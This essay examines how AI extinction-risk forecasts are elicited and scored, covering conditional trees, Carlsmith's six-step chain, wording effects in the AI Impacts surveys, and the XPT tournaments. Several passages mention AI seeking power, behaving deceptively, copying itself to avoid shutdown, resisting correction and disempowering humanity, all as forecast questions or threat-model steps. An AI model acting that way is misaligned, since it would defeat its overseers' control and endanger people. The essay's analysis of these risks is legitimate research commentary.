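*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

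This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the improvement in expected log score. Averaged over the two answers, it is 0.0134 in the example, out of a possible 0.1985, or about 6.8%. With the same beliefs, the question's value as a share of the maximum is twice what it is under the Brier score. Large proportional changes in small probabilities count for more under the log score, which matters a great deal when most of the forecasters put extinction below 1%.

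### Looking for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, wanted to know whether interviews with experts would produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked for the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Each person then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. These events form a *conditional tree*, a diagram with a branch for each way an event might turn out.

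The team turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated each one, spending about a minute per question. The team used these ratings, along with rankings by stand-ins for the experts, to choose most of the questions for a slower survey. The superforecasters gave careful answers on 13 of the study's questions and on ten popular ones from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of them. The table shows the average value of some of the questions as a percentage of the maximum.

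| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel finds that the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
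| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned with human goals | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI (the best website question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

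Among questions due by 2030, the study's own questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

The ninefold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the study's 2030 questions still averaged only 1.2% of the maximum. Most of them had also been selected partly on ratings from the same superforecasters, while the website questions were chosen for their popularity. As a check, the team kept two random questions from the bottom half of its list. These scored 0.02% and 0.26% with the superforecasters, no better than the popular questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from writing 75 questions and discarding the weak ones, which a website could do without interviewing anyone.

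One forecaster also accounts for most of the highest score for a 2030 question. He gave only a 0.5% chance to AI shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life, but said it would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for him and averaged about half a percent for the other seven. Under the Brier score, his 25% would have been about 5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers in the average, since one outlier among eight may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking of the top questions could change with a few more participants.

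The experts and the superforecasters also looked for different signs. The experts, who on average put extinction from AI at about 17%, learned most from whether anyone had built a capable and aligned system by 2070. The superforecasters, at 0.25%, learned almost nothing from that and more from actual harm. The experts valued the later questions at 5.9% of the maximum on average and the 2030 ones at only 0.63%, so they expected the rest of this decade to tell them very little. (A separate project that brought the two camps together also found that little due by 2030 would close the gap between them.)

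The conditional forecasts were unsteady. Forecasters often began with incoherent answers, giving extinction preceded by the indicator a higher probability than extinction overall, and had to be prompted to revise them. When seven of the superforecasters returned months later to consider four indicators in combination, two had raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Few of the indicators would have changed the typical superforecaster's estimate as much. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news or thinking through scenarios may have changed the two forecasters' minds.

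### Where the indicators stand

As of December 2026, none of the events in the table has reached its deadline. AI has not killed a million people. The second question could also settle as a "yes" if AI kept 5% of any country's adults from voting in a national election, but there is no sign that this has happened. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question, four of the indicators and the links between them. Most of these indicators can settle early only as a "yes", so the forecasts may be somewhat too high if the impatience Hoga and Lehmann found applies here too.

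The first deadline in the table is 30 June 2027, for OpenAI's announcement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) mentions that OpenAI has disbanded the team that was working on the problem, so a "no" looks likely. The question has a value of 0.28%, so the answer should hardly change the superforecasters' minds.

One question on the longer list is due to be resolved this year. The answer is yes if two of three conditions are met: respectable journals have published at least three review articles generated solely by AI, at least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use, and over 70% of leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they could not do their current research without AI. The app condition is probably met. The journal condition is harder to check because authors may not admit that AI did all the work, and the engineer condition depends on somebody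 running the survey.

Several of the other questions rely on opinion too. The pathogen question is whether 60% of a panel of experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be possible within 70 years, and whether 30% think it could cost less than $5 million. A tournament could settle this by 2030, but it would score forecasts of what experts believe about the distant future, so a forecaster who correctly predicts their answer would get full marks even if the experts are wrong about pathogens.

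### When a warning is good news

A disaster caused by AI could raise or lower estimates of extinction risk, because it would suggest that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments and companies into acting. The concerned experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if it didn't. Will Aldred called this surprising in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

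A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, the chance of extinction is 25%, and otherwise it is zero, so the overall risk is 5%. The chance of an accident is 60% if AI is hard to control and 10% if it isn't. After an accident, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 20% to 60%. If nobody reacts, the risk of extinction rises to 15%. Without an accident, it falls to 2.5%.

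Suppose people do react, and cut the risk in the dangerous case from 25% to 5%. The risk after an accident is then 3%, which is still higher than the risk without one. It would be lower only if the reaction cut the risk in the dangerous case by more than five-sixths.

Aldred also suggested that the most dangerous systems might be good at not giving any warning. If accidents are no more common when AI is hard to control, an accident is not evidence of danger, and any useful response to it would lower the risk. A decade without accidents would not be evidence of safety either.

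The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected this kind of harm to provoke much of a response. In its other project, a largely overlapping group considered a series of disasters in which AI killed many people or did great damage. That group said such disasters would lower its estimates of doom, mostly because they would provoke the reaction Aldred described.

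The wording of the questions therefore matters a great deal. The top question in the table requires both a million deaths and a panel's verdict that the response has not helped. This rules out the hopeful interpretation, which probably helps explain the question's high score. The expert who proposed the question about people losing access to money or elections had also specified an inadequate response, but the final version covers only the harm, so two forecasters could agree that the harm is 20% likely and still disagree about whether it would be good or bad news.

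### Multiplying the steps to disaster

A forecaster can also break the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. His argument has six steps. The outer columns of the table show the results if the probability of each of the first five is ten percentage points lower or higher.

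| Step, given the earlier ones | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that makes and carries out plans is possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 55% | 65% | 75% |
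| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Few people could say whether their probability for any of these steps is 40% or 50%, but raising five of them by ten percentage points increases the final estimate from 5% to 12%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that builds on his model, reports finding no published account of which steps had changed. The revision could therefore reflect one large change or several that are too small to defend separately.

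Critics of such estimates often mention the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a modest probability. A commenter on Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that this was why his estimate was so low. The fallacy arises partly because people judging a later step find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened.

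Suppose there are four steps, and the world is equally likely to be one in which AI is hard to control or one in which it is easy. In the hard world each step has an 80% chance, and in the easy world 20%. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The correct answer is

(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2 ≈ 21%

If the first step happens, a forecaster should suspect that she is in the hard world and raise her estimate for the second step from 50% to 68%. If the first three steps happen, her estimate for the fourth should be 79%. If she keeps saying 50% for each step, she will underestimate the probability that all four happen by a factor of more than three.

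Carlsmith accepted this concern, but in his reply to the comments he pointed out that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. He added an appendix with fewer premises and a version that argued in the opposite direction. This is a fair answer to the general objection, but it doesn't show whether he conditioned each step correctly.

Averaging a group's answers to each step causes a related problem. Superforecasters who later worked through Carlsmith's premises gave 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three steps, but 1% for the whole chain. Even if the first three steps were certain, the chain should be no higher than 0.5%, the product of the last three. This mismatch can arise because the typical answer to each step may come from different people, so the typical answers don't have to multiply to the typical total.

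### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain also counts only the disasters that pass through every step. Growiec and Prettner use four questions: whether AI that can do all valuable work arrives (*p₁*), whether it takes over the important decisions (*p₂*), whether its goals are misaligned (*p₃*), and, if they start out aligned, whether it resists correction when something later goes wrong (*p₄*). There are two routes to doom:

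p(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*

If every step has a 50% chance, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second about 6%, for a total of about 19%. Someone who considered only the first route would miss a third of the risk. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six premises, but that adjustment is itself a guess.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's framing makes safety the default. On the opposite view, humanity is safe only once it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and several things have to go right to get there. If there are five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of reaching safety is 33%. So someone who answers "80%" to every question can come out optimistic or pessimistic, depending on whether the questions list the requirements for disaster or for safety.

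Breaking a probability into steps shows what would change it. Growiec and Prettner list invented sets of probabilities that roughly match the totals of well-known people. One set has all four steps at 50%, giving 19%. Another makes the arrival of powerful AI certain and puts the remaining steps at 30%, 30% and 50%, giving 20%. The totals are close only because the differences between the steps cancel out. If such AI arrives, a person with the first set should double her estimate to about 38%, while a person with the second should not change hers.

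### Averages that a few bad cases dominate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues the opposite, that multiplying average answers makes the danger look too high. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed powerful AI would be invented. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. The essay then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied those answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate.

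One very low answer does make the whole product small, and no high answer can compensate, because a probability can't exceed 100%. But the geometric mean is the wrong number for most decisions. If we live on one of ten planets and don't know which, and nine have a 1% risk of extinction while the tenth has a 50% risk, our chance of extinction is the ordinary average, 5.9%. The geometric mean is about 1.5%. For the same reason, a forecaster with a range of probabilities for a single planet should report the weighted mean of those probabilities.

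Picking each answer separately also combines one person's pessimism about control with another's optimism about alignment, which removes any tendency for the same people to give high answers throughout. Asked directly for the overall risk, survey respondents gave an average of 23.2%. The essay's argument that we should find out which kind of world we live in is more persuasive. If most of the risk comes from a few very dangerous possibilities, an indicator that could rule them out would be far more useful than another attempt to refine the average.

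### Conditions that never come about

Indicators help people decide what to believe, but policymakers also want a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an event if someone takes a particular action. Yudkowsky has asked for estimates of this kind in place of an unconditional p(doom). Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, tried this at a two-day workshop with about 20 participants. The participants put the chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered the typical question, and the organisers warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

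Only one of those two figures can ever have its condition met, so the other will never be scored. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using prediction markets to make policy, explains that someone who pays 12 cents for such a contract usually gets her 12 cents back if the condition is not met. Honesty is still her best policy if the decision is unrelated to her forecast and to the outcome, because the decision then works like the lottery that checks only a few questions.

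### Forecasting under a policy and forecasting its effect

Even a perfect conditional forecast may be the wrong basis for a decision. *Causal Inference for Social Mobility and COVID-19* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) separates predictions, such as next week's cases in a county, from "what if" questions, such as what would happen if everyone wore masks. An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Half of all counties have a growing outbreak, and 80% of those introduce a mask mandate. The chance of many deaths in a county with a growing outbreak is 50% without a mandate and 40% with one. The other counties are calm, and 20% of them introduce a mandate. Their chance of many deaths is 10% without a mandate and 8% with one.

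The mask mandate cuts the risk of many deaths by a fifth in every county. But a forecaster who knows only whether a county has a mandate should put the chance of many deaths at 34% if it does and 18% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct and would score well. An official who read the difference between them as the effect of mandates would conclude that mandates nearly double the risk.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example closer to extinction, in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins the presidency and whether someone attacks the United States with nuclear weapons. A market would put the chance of an attack given a Clinton win at one in three, although her winning does nothing to cause one. Estimates of extinction risk given a pause in AI development could mislead people in the same way. Governments would be most likely to agree to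 a pause after something frightening happened, so extinction might be more likely in futures with a pause even if pausing always made people safer.

Indicators are still useful. A high temperature is good evidence of an infection even though it didn't cause the infection, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. But it is a mistake to assume that changing an indicator will reduce the danger. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers see who took a drug but don't decide who gets it. In both cases, the remedy is to make the decision at random. A health department could do this with mask mandates in a hundred counties, but no government would decide on a worldwide pause in AI this way.

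### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study such *performative* forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their simplest example, officials order social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% would lead to few cases, while a forecast of 10% would lead to many because nobody would distance, so no number she could publish would be correct.

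If officials reacted more gradually, a correct forecast might exist, though it would be hard to find. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 20% if everyone ignored it, and that each percentage point in a trusted forecast prompts enough safety work to cut the risk by 0.4 points. A forecast of 20% would bring the true risk down to 12%, and a forecast of zero would leave it at 20%. Only a forecast of about 14% would still be correct after people responded to it.

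Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can solve this part of the problem. The forecaster says there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which remains true whatever the officials do. But this works only if her forecast affects the number of cases through the officials' decision alone. A forecast of extinction could also affect where researchers choose to work and whether rival countries race each other, so making it conditional on a single policy would not be enough.

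The forecaster may also have a reason to lie. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of success and another 25%, and a government will choose whichever she rates higher. If she is honest, the government picks the first, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the government picks the second, and her expected score is about 0.19 (lower scores are better). A 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one, and nobody will test what she said about the better policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

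They offer two solutions. A decision-maker can pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Or she can observe several outcomes under each policy she uses, estimate how hard each was to predict, and adjust the scores accordingly. The first would work for a marketing campaign, and the second for a hospital with many patients. Neither works for extinction, because nobody could pay the forecaster after it happened and there are no repeated cases to observe.

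### What a settled indicator can score

A tournament can still test rival camps on events that happen before any catastrophe. One of the study's 2030 questions is whether developers or other experts will conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively. The concerned experts gave this a 66% chance on average, and the superforecasters 32%. Either answer would therefore favour the group that gave it the higher probability, by about two to one.

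A reader who starts out trusting the two camps equally would average their estimates of extinction, 17% and 0.25%, to get about 8.5%. If she then weighted the camps by how well they predicted this one event, a "yes" would raise her estimate to about 11% and a "no" would lower it to about 6%, even if neither camp changed its own estimate. But this assumes that whichever camp understands deceptive AI better also understands extinction better, which the score cannot test. The figures also come from only five experts and eight superforecasters.

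McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the participants after the 2030 questions have settled to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. If someone said she would raise her estimate from 5% to 13% after an accident but stays at 5%, she should be able to name the other evidence that kept her there. Tournaments can also score forecasts that link two checkable events, such as how likely a government is to pass a safety law within a year of a serious accident. They could test most of a long chain of events this way, but not the link from the last checkable event to extinction.

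That last link can matter more than all the others. The forecaster who gives an accident a 20% chance and extinction a 5% chance would raise the extinction estimate to 13% if the accident happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. A second forecaster gives the same two probabilities but thinks an accident would shock governments into acting, so he would lower his extinction estimate to 1% if it happened and raise it to 6% if it didn't. In 2030 both will get the same score for their accident forecasts, but if there has been an accident, the first will think extinction thirteen times as likely as the second does.

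## What changes people's numbers and what does not

Researchers can run two simpler checks on these numbers now, without waiting until 2030. If a person's number reflects a settled belief, it should stay the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. It should also change when she learns of new evidence or a good argument she hadn't considered.

### One name for many events

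Neither check works unless people are answering the same question, and people who give a p(doom) often aren't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Wikipedia's definition, which the paper quotes in a footnote, is much wider and covers any "existentially catastrophic outcomes" that result from AI. The paper gives Hinton's figure as 50%, but he mentioned 10% to the BBC. He may have changed his mind or been thinking of different events or dates, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

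People who give these probabilities define the outcome differently. Hubinger meant the death of everyone, McCaslin and colleagues meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, and Carlsmith also counted a permanent loss of control. Their deadlines differ too, and some people assume that powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and that doom has a 10% chance if it does and none otherwise, can truthfully report 10% with that assumption or 5% without it.

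People's numbers depend a lot on which event they are asked about. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), said his team found that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from AI annoying people to AI causing extinction, and that the team spent about six months writing precise definitions. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, but 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then. These answers are consistent, since the second event is much easier to bring about. If two people each report only a p(doom), their numbers may differ fourfold because they have different events in mind, even if they agree about the risks.

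### A narrower event with a higher number

The best-known evidence on how wording affects answers comes from AI Impacts, whose surveys seemed to give a higher median probability for a narrower event than for a broader one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction.

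| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

AI could cause extinction without humans losing control of it, for example if someone used an obedient AI to design a deadly virus. The event in the bottom row is therefore narrower than the one in the top row, yet its median is twice as high. If the same people had answered both questions and produced these medians, many of them would have been incoherent. But nobody saw more than one of these questions, and separate groups can produce any pair of medians without anyone contradicting themselves.

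The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance in who received which question. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and a smaller AI Impacts survey in 2022 produced the same two medians. So some researchers would probably have given a higher number if they had received the other wording. People may find extinction easier to imagine when a question names a cause, or they may read the question as "if people can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", which is a different probability and can be higher without inconsistency.

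Another comparison does show inconsistency within individuals, because nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. The researchers gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" 9% on average. Nearly the same people averaged about 16.6% on the three extinction questions.

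If every researcher had been coherent, the 9% would have been at least as high as the 16.6%, because "extremely bad" includes extinction along with other disasters, and assuming that such powerful machines exist should, if anything, make a disaster more likely. Some researchers might think that permanent disempowerment isn't extremely bad, or that weaker AI is more dangerous, but those views probably don't explain the whole gap. The question format probably matters too. A researcher who has to divide 100% among outcomes must consider the good ones, while a researcher asked only about extinction isn't prompted to.

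The same researchers were just as sensitive to wording when they forecast AI progress. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An even chance of the task milestone was 17 years away when the survey gave a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when it gave years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues conclude that even a large group's combined answer to one question may not be an accurate guide.

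Several AI researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some assumed that machines would outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on risks from AI. Grace replied that learning whether most AI researchers are concerned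 about extinction is worth at least one survey.

The results don't support all of these complaints. The question that assumed powerful machines produced the lowest average, and the question that named a mechanism produced the highest, so changing these features as the critics wished might have raised the averages. Mitchell's concern about who replied is harder to answer, because only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part and nobody knows what the rest think.

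### Two per cent or one in thirty million

These effects are tiny compared with one the Forecasting Research Institute found among the public. Alongside the XPT, the institute recruited several hundred American college graduates online and asked them for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger first thought the institute might as well have asked random people on the internet from the start.

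The institute then surveyed the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten events of known probability, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

For AI, the median fell 600,000-fold, though the group had received no new information about AI. A safety measure worth funding only when the risk is above 1% would be justified at the first median and far from worth it at the second. The same group gave both sets of answers, so this result, unlike the three AI Impacts medians, shows that many individuals had no settled number to report.

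The lower number isn't necessarily the better one. The experts and the superforecasters both put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate for *all* causes together was 1 in 15 million, about 600 times lower. Some people may have just picked a number near the bottom of the list. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest events, several people again chose the lowest number on offer. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to express that the risk is very low.

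The experiment also changed two things at once, adding rare events and replacing percentages with odds. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. The first group's estimates should stay near 2% if odds alone lower them by making people think of lotteries, while the second group's should stay near 2% if the rare events lower them.

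Comparisons can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. One guess doesn't prove that comparisons help, but researchers can test whether they do by using risks whose true size is known. An experiment led by Atanasov was doing this with a few hundred people. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers for rare events, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

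People who don't often handle small probabilities may also use ordinary-looking percentages to mean "unlikely". Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the chance that AI would cause extinction. She wanted to be optimistic and settled on about 15%, five times the median of the XPT's AI experts. In an earlier survey of Americans that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was also about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The XPT's public median for the same event and date was 2%. The two samples differ, so wording may not explain the gap, but neither figure can be treated as the public's view.

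When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had tried the odds version on the experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by only a factor of 1,000, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

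### Four months of argument

Testing whether people respond to good arguments is harder, because someone who has already heard an argument has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. The XPT at least gave people plenty of time, some money and well-informed opponents. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, was for people who would work in teams on explanations that persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

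The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment.

Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage participants explained their reasoning in writing, producing more than five million words in total. The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024, used reciprocal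 scoring for the long-range questions, and paid extra to people who both persuaded others and predicted others' forecasts well.

These were the final medians for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, because of AI | 12% | 2% |
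| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The agreement in the bottom row suggests that the experts don't simply give higher numbers to every unlikely event, since they would then have given higher numbers for asteroids too. The two groups disagreed only where there is no long record to count from. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, as one would expect if part of each number came from a general sense of how fragile the world is, and not from anything about AI.

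The groups also disagreed little about how fast AI would improve. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. More worried people expected faster progress, but they also thought that AI would be harder to align with human values and that people would use dangerous systems anyway.

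According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers had expected debate to bring the experts and superforecasters together. On the questions where the two groups had disagreed most, including extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end. Karger recalled one question where the gap did shrink, from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but the experts' estimate stayed about ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

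If those round figures are right, both groups must have cut their estimates by roughly half. Going from 6% to 3% brought an expert closer to the superforecasters, but a superforecaster who went from 0.6% to 0.3% moved away from the experts, which would be odd to call persuasion. Some of the change may also have come from people dropping out, which can shift a median even if nobody changes their mind. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

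In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs can't disagree about a probability once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. So the XPT participants who kept disagreeing either started from different beliefs, as the two ideal reasoners in the LessWrong post did, or weren't perfectly rational, or didn't trust each other to be.

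Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely believes that AI becomes dangerous only when it is much stronger than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because these people had months to find out what the others thought.

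Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They argued in written threads, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and barely knew their teammates, who mostly appeared under anonymous usernames. One wanted calls where people could examine the assumptions behind each view. Another wondered whether starting in separate teams had made people stubborn. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* reports that the two groups later proved about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, so neither could point to a better record.

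### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute's next project dealt with several of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The researchers found the 11 concerned participants, all experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

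Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. They discussed the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

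In percentage points, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way to the sceptics' estimate, while the sceptics moved less than a thousandth of the way to the concerned group's. Relative to their starting estimates, though, both groups moved by a fifth, the concerned group down and the sceptics up. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants didn't attribute their changes to anything they had heard in the project.

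The two groups don't seem to disagree because of a misunderstanding, since each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. So the researchers asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best cruxes they found should close the gap between the groups by about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

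It is less surprising than it sounds that no question did better. Coherent people expect their own estimates to stay the same on average, so each side can expect a question to close the gap only by moving the other side. That requires the two sides to disagree about the likely answer. Karger gave the example of an event that would alarm both groups. The sceptics gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If a concerned participant thinks the event has an even chance, she should expect the sceptics to end up at about 0.55% on average, which would leave almost the whole gap open. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if a single question were likely to settle most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

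As in the study by McCaslin and colleagues, different evidence would change the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group. Whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown was among the questions whose answers would change estimates most. The sceptics typically didn't trust theoretical arguments for AI risk but said that such a demonstration would move them. A "no" would reassure the concerned group, because it would mean several more years of progress without such abilities. Apart from this question, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in aligning AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Faster economic growth from AI, which people often bring up in these debates, would not have changed either group's estimates much.

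Changing the event and the deadline produced the most surprising result. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human wellbeing. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics put existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.12%. Their figure for the wider set of disasters over the longer period was 250 times that, and they could have given either number if asked only for their "p(doom)".

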